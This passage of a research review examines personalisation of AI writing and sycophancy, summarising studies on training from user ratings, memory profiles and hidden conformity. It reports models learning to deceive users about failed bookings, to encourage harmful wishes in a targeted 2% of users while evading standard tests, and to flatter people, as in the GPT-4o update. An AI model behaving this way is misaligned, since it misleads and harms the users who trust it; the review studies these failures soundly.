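where $RM_b$ is the score from reward model $b$ and $w_b^i$ is the weight that user $i$ gives it. These users disagreed far more than users simulated in the common way, by giving a model a description such as a person's job or age. With the descriptions, one answer won a majority of users on nearly 90% of prompts. With the weighted combinations, this happened on only about half.

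In the main test of borrowing, each new user had made five past choices, possibly on unrelated topics. The system worked as follows:

1. It converted the answers the user liked and disliked into vectors, subtracted the disliked from the liked, and averaged the differences. The result pointed in the direction of the user's taste.
2. It compared this vector with those of 10,000 earlier users and found the 20 most similar.
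3. From those 20 histories, it took three preferred answers to prompts like the new one and placed them in the model's input as examples.

This worked only slightly better than using the new user's own five choices. Zollo and colleagues describe their method as relatively naive, and a better representation of users might help more. Borrowing gives similar users drafts based on the same examples, which could make their texts more alike.

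A system can score higher without learning the user's taste. In another test, the researchers gave the model answers that the user had disliked but labelled them as favourites. The model still scored higher than it did with no examples, probably because stronger models had written all the examples and it could imitate their quality.

### Learning what the user rewards, right or wrong

All these methods treat the user's reaction as evidence of what a good answer would be. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the assumption explicit in a proof about self-distillation. They suppose that the user has a hidden reward $r(x,y,o)$, which measures how satisfying it is to send reply $o$ after answer $y$. They then make two idealised assumptions. The first is that the user is more likely to send replies with a higher reward:

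$$p(o \mid x,y) = \frac{p(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y,o)}}{Z(x,y)}$$

Here $p(o \mid x)$ is how likely the reply was before the user saw the answer, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second assumption is that the model updates perfectly when it sees the reply, in accordance with Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x,o)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \frac{p(o \mid x,y)}{p(o \mid x)}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second, taking logarithms and averaging over the user's possible replies gives

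$$\text{average score of } y = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the average reward for answer $y$. On this interpretation, training for a higher score means training for a higher hidden reward. The match is not exact even under these assumptions, because $Z$ also depends on the answer, but the direction is clear.

The formula has no term for whether the answer is true. If the analyst is happier with a note that omits the cost of switching, that note gets a higher reward, even if the omission leads her to choose the wrong supplier. A more efficient learning method would not fix this, because it would more reliably find the answers she likes, including the misleading ones.

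Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that their method alone cannot distinguish harmless signals from harmful ones. They suggest adding principles to the prompt the model receives when it rescores its answer, which would give it a second standard alongside the user's reaction. For example, one principle could be to follow requests about tone but keep any qualification that affects a decision.

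### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

In an early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely, and the updated model began the next round.

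The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What earned better ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning an error the user could not see | To pretend the booking had worked, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice about a first risky act, such as smoking | Getting the user to do it, because the simulation made the experience pleasant | To leave out the harms and encourage the act |
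| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights showed the same pattern.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This was least realistic for the therapy-style conversations, since many people would value an unwelcome truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the training in that setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background information initially implied that the 2% were gullible or overdependent, but the result did not depend on that cue.

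This targeting is a form of personalisation that maximises ratings. The model earns the highest total by treating the two groups differently, because encouraging everyone would earn bad ratings from 98% of users and encouraging nobody would miss good ratings from the other 2%. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if developers train separate weights for each user, but they demonstrated the targeting only in the therapy-style setting.

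Safeguards helped only sometimes. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced bad behaviour, but in the booking task it replaced one form of deception with a less obvious one. The trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

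Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the problem, as training on ratings often left the scores unchanged. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved some scores without removing the harmful behaviour. When the researchers had one trained model reason in writing before answering, its reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user.

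None of the users were real, and the researchers call the smoking scenario unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this would happen in a commercial product.

### What real ratings add

Meta later ran a similar kind of training with real reactions, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The signal was the heart emoji, which users of Meta's chatbot added to about 0.1% of its messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed in how heavily hearts counted in training. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

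A small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger one raised it by 28%, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. Helpfulness scores, which came from a reward model trained on experts' judgements, fell by about 4% and 16% respectively.

The model's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, so the version with the larger weight began saying goodbye even when users weren't leaving. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

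This experiment showed that real users' reactions can reward something other than a useful answer. It did not show a model manipulating vulnerable people, as the simulation by Williams and colleagues did, but an average over a million prompts would be a poor way to detect harm confined to a few users.

Users can also give good ratings to conversations that risk more serious harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than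 average.

Some users sent personal messages written by the assistant and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". A rating given when the draft appears cannot reflect that regret. However, the data are observational, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also consider whether some people have a lasting wish to defer to the assistant.

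Ratings are only one source of sycophancy, and perhaps not the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces the behaviour through the training of fully open models and concludes that it arises mostly before preference training, when models learn from ordinary text and example answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing datasets of human preferences reward agreement only weakly and unevenly. These findings mainly concern fixed collections of comparisons. A company that keeps retraining on its own users' reactions could still amplify a weak preference for agreement, because each new model would produce more of whatever users approved of in the previous round.

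### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had such a problem with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. It began releasing an update on 24 April 2025, and all users had it by the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in two 2025 statements, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

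OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

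Memory may also have contributed. The update changed how the model used it, and OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they generally did. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed.

Before release, the update had done well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and the release process included no automated test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

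The trial with users was especially unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use, which largely reflect whether people were pleased. If training on ratings had taught the model to please people even when that made it less honest, the change would have looked like an improvement in the results.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's background instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials went well.

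OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its response included more personalisation, such as a choice of default personalities and new ways for users to influence the model's output directly. These options give people more control over tone, but they do not protect someone who would choose the more flattering assistant.

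### Why satisfaction is a poor test

Many people probably would choose it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared how often people and 11 language models endorsed what someone had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. The clearest examples came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

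They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers had set the model either to support or to challenge them, and the supportive version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

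The table shows the average rating (from 1 to 7) after a supportive response minus the average rating after a critical one.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the quality of the supportive responses about 9% to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the supportive model 6% to 9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. A company that chose between the two models by ratings or repeat visits would therefore choose the one that made people less willing to apologise.

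Neutral, machine-like replies influenced participants' judgement of the dispute about as much as warm ones, so a user who asks for a less gushing style may still receive unwarranted agreement. Labelling replies as AI-generated did not reduce their influence either, although participants trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them.

The imagined disputes give clearer evidence of bad advice than the live chats, because the Reddit community had already judged who was at fault. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right, and the researchers had only the participants' accounts. The experiments also compared support with criticism without a neutral condition, so they cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of being challenged. They measured people's intentions after one exchange, not their later behaviour.

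Even so, participants had trouble recognising the problem and often described the supportive model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was only repeating their own view.

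## Can a model fit its writing to a particular reader or venue, and do people prefer the result?

A model can fit its writing to a reader or venue if it has enough information about them, but people do not reliably prefer the result. In one recent test, writers gave high ratings to emails that a system had helped them tailor to the recipient. In another, hired judges rated more than half of the personalised answers no better than generic ones.

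Most of the methods described so far learn from the person who gives the feedback, who is often not the intended reader. For example, the analyst edits her briefing notes for a director who has to act on them.

### Writer, reader and venue

A draft may have to satisfy a writer's preference (how they like to write), a reader's need (what they must know to understand and use the text) and a venue's norm (what a place of publication expects, such as a word limit or a standard way of reporting statistics).

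Suppose the analyst studies 40 firms that switched supplier and finds that they paid 8% less over the next quarter, leaving out the cost of the switch. With invented figures, she might report the finding like this:

| Where it appears | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Journal abstract | Forty firms that switched supplier had purchasing costs 8% lower in the following quarter (95% confidence interval: 3% to 13%). We did not measure transition costs. |
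| Public forum | Firms that changed supplier paid about 8% less for the next three months. But changing supplier costs money too, and we didn't count that, so you may not come out ahead. |
| Note to a colleague | The 8% covers one quarter and leaves out switching costs, so please don't put it in the budget yet. |

The journal expects a sample size and a confidence interval (a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is), so the abstract gives both. Many forum readers would not know how to interpret the interval, but they need to know that the saving might disappear. The colleague already knows how the study worked and mainly needs to know whether he can use the number.

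A system that relied only on the analyst's profile ("brief, no caveats") would spoil all three versions. Readers' needs can also conflict with a venue's norms. Confident posts may get more votes on a forum, but a shop owner who is about to switch needs the warning. A journal's word limit may leave no room to explain a term that readers from another field don't know.

In such conflicts, the writer usually loses little by giving up a favourite phrase, while a reader who misses the warning may lose money. The writer can reword the warning for each audience and leave out what the reader already knows, but the estimate should not sound more certain on the forum than in the journal.

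### How people adjust to an audience

People routinely adapt their language to their audience. In *Language style as audience design*, Bell (1984) argued that speakers change style mainly in response to the people they are addressing. He had studied radio newscasters in New Zealand, some of whom switched between stations during the day, working from the same studios, and used a consistently different style for each station.

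A popular explanation at the time was that people speak more formally when they pay more attention to their speech. Bell thought it implausible that newscasters paid more attention on one station than on another. He also re-examined an experiment that supporters of this theory had cited. In it, noise in headphones stopped people hearing themselves, and they faced either towards or away from the interviewer.

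Bell estimated how often one speaker gave the "th" in words such as "thing" its standard pronunciation. Facing away lowered the rate by 24 percentage points without noise and by 9 points with it. Noise raised the rate by 5 points when the speaker faced away and lowered it by 10 points otherwise. But for the "th" in "them" and "those", noise had a larger effect than facing away (13 points compared with 4). These mixed results from one speaker can't settle the matter, and the newscasters are better evidence.

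If Bell is right, one style description per user is not enough, because each person writes differently for different readers. Bell also argued that the styles a person shifts among come from differences between groups of speakers. If so, a loss of variety between users could eventually leave each writer with fewer styles to choose from. But his evidence is mostly about small features of speech, and talking more like one's listeners is different from giving them information they lack.

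### Describing the audience to the model

The simplest way to adapt a draft is to describe the recipient and the situation in the model's input, such as "for my director, who has two minutes and knows the contract". A system can also store preferences by context, as CIPHER does, and retrieve those from similar past tasks. To fit a venue, software can retrieve texts published there and add them to the input as examples. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such methods are limited by the quality of their retrieval and may struggle when there is little data to draw on. For example, an analyst emailing a new client for the first time has no earlier emails to that client to retrieve.

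Users may also find it hard to describe their audience. *PersonaMail* began with eight people writing difficult emails, such as requests for a pay rise. Seven found the tone settings in existing tools, such as "professional" or "friendly", too rigid or not expressive enough. The researchers then reviewed 97 papers on communication and built a system that works as follows:

1. The user says what the email is for. A panel offers factors that affect tone, such as how well she knows the recipient and which of them has more power. She chooses a value for each and can qualify it in her own words.
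2. The model writes a draft, and software divides it into parts, such as the greeting and the justification. Each part has labels for the strategy behind it. If she changes "vague reason" to "full disclosure", the model rewrites that part.
3. When she edits the text herself, the software asks why. It stores both versions and her reason in a "stylebook", along with descriptions of the recipient and occasion, and can offer the same kind of edit later.
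4. She can save her factor settings as an "anchor" for a type of recipient or situation. For a new email, a model keeps the settings that still apply and changes the rest.

Asking for a reason helps because edits alone may not show why the user made them. If the analyst cut a caveat because her director already knew it, the stylebook could record that reason, and notes to other people could keep the caveat.

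Sixteen people, mostly students or early in their careers, tested the system. Each wrote one email with Google's Gemini chatbot and Gmail, then three with PersonaMail, which used the same Gemini model. They rated PersonaMail's first drafts at 5.81 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for Gemini's. After revision, the scores were 6.94 and 6.12. Participants also considered about 11 factors in PersonaMail, but mentioned fewer than three in their ordinary prompts. The system took longer at first and saved time later:

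| Average time | Gemini and Gmail | PersonaMail, first email | PersonaMail, later emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the task | 6 min 2 s | 10 min 21 s | 4 min 18 s |
| Revising the draft | 9 min 22 s | 7 min 30 s | 4 min 37 s |
| Total | 15 min 24 s | 17 min 51 s | 8 min 55 s |

Some of the later saving may come from practice, since everyone used Gemini first and the three PersonaMail tasks were similar. More seriously, the writers rated their own emails and no recipient did. The paper cites evidence that people overestimate how well they convey tone by email, because they "hear" their own meaning as they write. The results therefore show that writers felt better served, but don't show whether their readers were. A test of the analyst's forum post would have to ask readers whether they could explain why the saving might disappear.

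The system may also preserve the writer's misjudgements of other people, because all the feedback comes from her. The researchers warn that it could entrench habits such as apologising too much to senior colleagues. Saved anchors are sensitive because they can reveal whom a user fears or wants to impress.

### How a venue's average can become a rule

A system can learn conventions from a journal's published abstracts that aren't in the journal's guidelines. But the abstracts don't show which conventions the journal requires and which its authors just tend to follow. They also come only from accepted papers, so a feature common among them may be just as common among rejected papers and may have played no part in acceptance.

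Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of a journal's abstracts open with a gap in earlier research and 40% with the main finding. Editors are happy with both. Every author now uses an assistant that picks three of last year's abstracts at random and copies whichever opening is more common among them. If $p$ is the share that opened with a gap last year, this year's expected share is

$$p' = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

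The first term is the chance that all three examples open with a gap, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. The share rises from 60% to about 65% after one year, 72% after two and 80% after three, without any editor asking for the change. An assistant that always chose the journal's most common opening would raise the share to 100% in the first year, while one that copied a single random example would, on average, leave it at 60%.

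In this calculation, the loss of variety comes from following the majority, not from using examples as such. A real journal would also have authors who ignore the assistant and editors who like a change, which could slow the loss. But writers have their own incentives to conform, which could speed it up. If reviewers came to see the rarer opening as a mistake, the common one would in effect be required.

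Models can also use a genre's stock phrases without seeing any examples from a venue. In the cover letters that Zhang, Bu and Dhillon studied in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), suggestions that weren't adapted to the writer's style often used phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset". Giving the model a sample of the writer's work helped it match the writer's formality and rhythm. But one personalised suggestion was still "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact", which could appear in almost anyone's letter.

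### Judges often see no improvement

A user who asks a chatbot for advice is also the reader of the answer, so a user profile describes the audience. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used 550 real conversations to test whether models use such profiles well. Hired annotators judged whether the facts that a model extracted about a user were sound, which facts mattered for a new request, and whether an answer that used the relevant facts was better than a generic one.

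Problems began with the profile, where annotators found fault with an additional 22% of the facts when these came from real conversations rather than the synthetic ones researchers often use for testing. More than half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as "is learning French" from a single translation request. Another 16% mistook details of the task for facts about the user. For example, a model inferred from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. This is a particular risk when people write for different audiences, because a text written in a role gives little information about the writer.

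Models also used too much of the profile. Each annotator considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a new request, while the models selected 40% to 60%. One small model judged "the user is creative" relevant to a simple factual question, on the grounds that the answer could be linked to creative processes. After the model was trained on the annotators' judgements, they agreed with 61% of its selections, up from 27%, but it missed more of the facts they considered relevant.

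In the final stage, the researchers gave five models only the facts that most annotators had judged relevant. Even then, annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones. Answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly better on average than their generic versions, while those from two open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, were slightly worse.

When the same five models acted as judges, they all gave the personalised answers higher scores than people did. Their scores correlated only weakly with human ratings, at best about 0.37. Several open models scored answers higher when they mentioned a personal fact outright, for instance by starting with "Given your interest in machine learning". People's ratings were about the same whether or not an answer did this.

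This is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on model judges, including much of Jin and colleagues' evidence for training with personas. However, the annotators judged answers meant for somebody else and agreed with one another only modestly. The users themselves might have appreciated details that meant nothing to a stranger. More than 45% of answers also did improve, so a system that could tell when to personalise would be useful.

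### What people want and what their chatbots do

Whether people want a personalised answer depends heavily on the request. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States about 60 possible questions. Two-thirds wanted a personalised answer to "What should I make for dinner tonight?", but only 21% wanted one when asking for a simple Python function. In a second study, 800 people put standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and sent back the answers. Both studies took place in April and May 2025, so they describe earlier versions of these products.

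The researchers compared how much personalisation people wanted with how much chatbots provided on seven requests for recommendations. They measured personalisation as the share of suggestions that fell outside the five most common ones. By this measure, the chatbots usually personalised more than people wanted. But the measure also includes random variation between replies, so it may exaggerate how much the answers depended on the user.

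The evidence of too little personalisation is firmer. People wanted more variety in cuisines than they got. Even with access to personal information, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, Chinese food to three and Vietnamese to one.

Simulated users gave very different results from real ones. When the researchers stated the user's gender in the prompt, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Little Women* to every woman and no men. When they stated that the user was Black, it always recommended *Black Panther*, which ChatGPT recommended to only one of the 400 real users.

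Such stereotyping helps explain why some people are uneasy about personalisation even when generic answers serve them badly. On a scale from 0 to 10, Black participants worried more than white participants about generic answers (6.2 against 4.8) and much more about stereotyped ones (6.4 against 3.6). Women worried more than men about both. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues call this a double bind, because people risk stereotyped answers with personalisation on and generic ones with it off.

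Seeing personalised answers also seems to have put people off. After looking at what ChatGPT had stored about them, 91% of participants said they would continue to use its memory, but only 26% said so by the end of the study. The questions included some on loans and housing, where personalisation may be especially unwelcome, so the drop might have been smaller after a month of ordinary use. Still, the drop suggests that agreeing to a memory feature in advance is weak evidence that someone will like its effects. Most participants (68%) had not known that the stored memories existed.

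### Whose text does it feel like?

Two experiments on writing with AI reached opposite conclusions about whether personalisation makes people feel that a text is theirs. In one, by Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 176 people wrote an email alone, a proposal with suggestions from a model, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a model presented as a writing coach. Half of them, chosen at random, provided a sample of their writing, from which a model extracted five features of their style. Suggestions were at most one sentence long, and people had to ask for them.

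The other study, *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), had 46 people read two opposing articles and write an essay. For one group, the model based its suggestions only on passages the writer had highlighted, and for the other, on the full articles. The table shows the effect of personalisation in each experiment.

| | Sample of the writer's style | Writer's own highlights |
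|---|---|---|
| What the system adapted | The style of its suggestions | The selection of source material |
| Feeling of ownership (1 to 7) | +0.43 | −1.08 |
| Share of the final text written by AI | +5 percentage points | +21 percentage points |

A likely reason for the difference is that people in the highlighting group changed how they read. They knew the model would use their highlights, and they marked 45% of the text, compared with 5% in the other group. They spent longer reading but made about a third as many edits, and 92% of the words in their final essays came unchanged from the model. They probably felt less like authors because they had so little left to write. The model's suggestions were also longer than in the first experiment, so people could hand over more of the work at once.

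A style sample made up only part of the loss in ownership. Compared with writing the email alone, ownership fell by about one point with ordinary suggestions and by 0.85 with Emma's, while the gain from a sample was 0.43. The tasks also differed, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Providing a sample may itself have made people feel more involved. Personalisation made no difference to the texts' quality, as rated by two people and a model, so there was no sign that it gave readers a better result.

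In both experiments, personalisation increased the share of text that came from the model. A suggestion that sounds like the writer or draws on passages she chose is easier to accept. The writer then contributes fewer words of her own, which matters for variety as well as ownership.

### Personal details in the wrong place

A profile can also make answers worse when it is irrelevant to the request. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for this over-personalisation with 1,700 items built from long conversations involving 20 people. The items cover irrelevant personal references, sycophancy and repetition. In one, someone who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two standards for sending web pages, and the answer should not mention cooking.

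For repetition, the researchers ask several different questions about one of the user's interests. They convert the $N$ answers into vectors $\mathbf{e}_1, \dots, \mathbf{e}_N$ and compute

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)$$

$S$ measures within-user variety. The cosine measures how similar two answers are, so $S$ is higher when they vary more. The table shows some results for GPT-4o mini on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Simple retrieval adds similar past material to the input, while the more elaborate MemU summarises and organises memories.

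| Test | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| Question that only looks related to the profile | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Resisting a user's factual error | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| Variety across answers | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |

Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61% across all the models and memory systems. The memory systems often retrieved something even when nothing was relevant, and the models gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

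A model without memory has no personal details to misuse, so its near-perfect scores on the first two tests are expected. The fall in resistance to factual errors is more worrying, because knowing a user's interests should not make a false claim more acceptable. However, the questions are synthetic, and a model marked the answers in the irrelevance and sycophancy tests. Zhang, Liu and August showed that using a model to judge personalisation is unreliable. Some similarity between answers may also be appropriate when the same person asks about the same interest.

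Hu and colleagues tried filtering or compressing the retrieved memories before the model used them. The methods that helped most raised scores by up to 20%, but they often made the model worse at questions that required it to remember the user.

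## When does adapting to a user become hidden conformity?

Adapting to a user becomes hidden conformity when a system changes the substance of an answer to suit that person, without a good reason and without saying so. Most vegans are glad if an assistant leaves meat out of its recipes, but few people would want it to leave out evidence against their political views.

In tests, giving a model information about a user often makes it agree with that user more, including when the user is wrong. But the size of the effect varies greatly between models, and most of the evidence comes from invented users or small samples.

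### Three questions about an answer

Three questions help to separate useful adaptation from hidden conformity:

- Would the substance of the answer change if only the user's profile changed?
- Is there a good reason for the change?
- Does the system tell the user about it?

Substance here means what an answer includes and the stance it takes, not its style. Models give different answers to the same request by chance, so a fair comparison needs several answers for each profile.

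A good reason to adapt an answer is a request from the user, or a fact about the user that changes which answer is correct or useful. Someone with a nut allergy needs different recipes from someone without one. A user's hope that a claim is true is not a reason to present it as true.

The analyst's note that silently omits the cost of switching supplier fails the test, because she needs to know that cost as much as any colleague would.

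The table applies the test to a dietary preference, a political view and a false belief.

| In the profile | Change with a good reason | Hidden conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Is vegan | Suggesting dinners without meat or dairy | Not mentioning vitamin B12 when she asks whether her diet lacks anything |
| Is conservative | Judging a policy by conservative principles because she asked for that | Explaining only policies that conservatives favour when she asked what the options are |
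| Believes that vaccines cause autism | Explaining what was wrong with the study behind the claim | Describing the question as still open |

Users normally expect an assistant to adapt to their diet, so it needn't announce this every time. Disclosure matters more when the assistant has guessed the preference. An assistant that infers veganism from one request for a vegan recipe might leave most of a city's restaurants out of its next list, and the user would have no way of knowing. A short note ("vegan places only") would let the user correct the mistake.

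Adapting to political views is harder to judge, because two answers can differ in substance and both be accurate. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on election integrity. One answer proposed photo identification for voters, and another paper ballots. Neither is wrong, but if the user's politics decided which one she received, she would get a one-sided picture of the debate without knowing it.

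When a user holds a false belief, their profile can reasonably affect the model's explanation but not its conclusion. Disclosing the adaptation would not be enough, because an answer adapted to a false belief is still false. A reply can also conform to a false belief without endorsing it. In an example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the sycophantic reply mentions "various theories" and describes the science as "still debated", but leaves out the strong scientific consensus against the claim.

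In *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, Tolety, Mika and colleagues argue for the simpler rule that if a question has a verifiable answer, only the style should vary between users. This works as long as the user's circumstances count as part of the question. For example, whether a painkiller is safe has a verifiable answer, but the answer may be different for someone who is pregnant.

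### What ChatGPT stores without a request

Hidden conformity can start with a profile that the user has never read. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who obtained their data from OpenAI and donated it. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries for 65 of the users.

In 84 entries (4%), the preceding message seemed to ask for the entry, with words such as "remember", "store" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request. A keyword search can miss requests, but it would have to miss a great many to change this result much. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used a search that covered several languages and allowed for misspellings. It detected no request for over 95% of entries from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria,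 Brazil and Pakistan.

According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. But users can't learn from this general notice which details the system has saved or when they affect an answer.

Of the entries that Dash and colleagues examined, 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. Nearly three-quarters of these recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences and goals. A system could use such information to help people or to tell them what they want to hear.

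Most entries were faithful to what users had written. A model acting as judge rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some ratings were low because the judge had no access to files that users had uploaded. The weaker inferences often look harmless, as when "Give me bands like Nirvana" became "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true. But the same kind of inference could turn a question about a political party into a record of support for it. Zaman and Hoque also report that ChatGPT's memory recorded temporary symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits.

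Dash and colleagues also measured faithfulness by word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in a memory entry also appeared in the user's history, but this history included earlier memory entries. The overlap was 47% when they compared the entry with only the message that had triggered it. An entry can therefore look well supported partly because it repeats an older one.

Both studies examined separately saved entries. A newer OpenAI design, which the company calls "dreaming", combines information from many conversations in the background. This probably makes it harder to trace a line in the profile back to something the user wrote.

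### How real users' histories change the answers

Jain and colleagues tested whether information about real people changes a model's responses to them. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary requests, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then added each student's conversations, or a memory profile based on those conversations, to the input of GPT 4.1 Mini and other models.

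They first measured agreement, using ten disputes adapted from the same Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. As in that study, the community had blamed the poster in each dispute. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the poster had done anything wrong. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without any context, then the change in percentage points when the model received each kind of context. The unrelated conversations were machine-written and contained nothing about any user.

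| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | User's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | not significant | not significant | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | not significant | not significant |

Jain and colleagues write these changes with a percent sign ("+45%"), but they are percentage points. Each reply scored 0 or 1, and the figures are coefficients from a linear regression, so 0.45 means 45 more sycophantic replies in every hundred. A 45% relative increase would have raised Gemini's rate from 30% to only about 44%. Because the regression adjusts for whether participants were men and whether they were liberals, the coefficient applies to those who were neither. Averaged over all 38 participants, Gemini's increase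 is about 42 points, which would raise its rate to roughly 72%.

Some of the added agreement had little to do with the individual user. For Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, conversations that weren't about any specific person raised agreement almost as much as the user's own conversations did. A test that only swaps one user's profile for another would miss this effect, because both profiles might make the model more agreeable. A test for hidden conformity should therefore also include answers that the model gives without a profile.

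The large effect of the memory profiles may come partly from how the researchers used them. The profiles described personality, and the prompt instructed the model to respond "based on the personality traits". Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information itself. They could not directly test the memory features of commercial chatbots, which may use quite different prompts. The results for Llama are also less certain, because it produced gibberish with 38% of users' conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

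The researchers also measured mirroring, meaning how closely an answer reflects the user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on ten political topics, with and without access to the participant's conversations. Participants rated from 1 to 4 how similar each explanation was to their own views. On average, the conversations made no significant difference.

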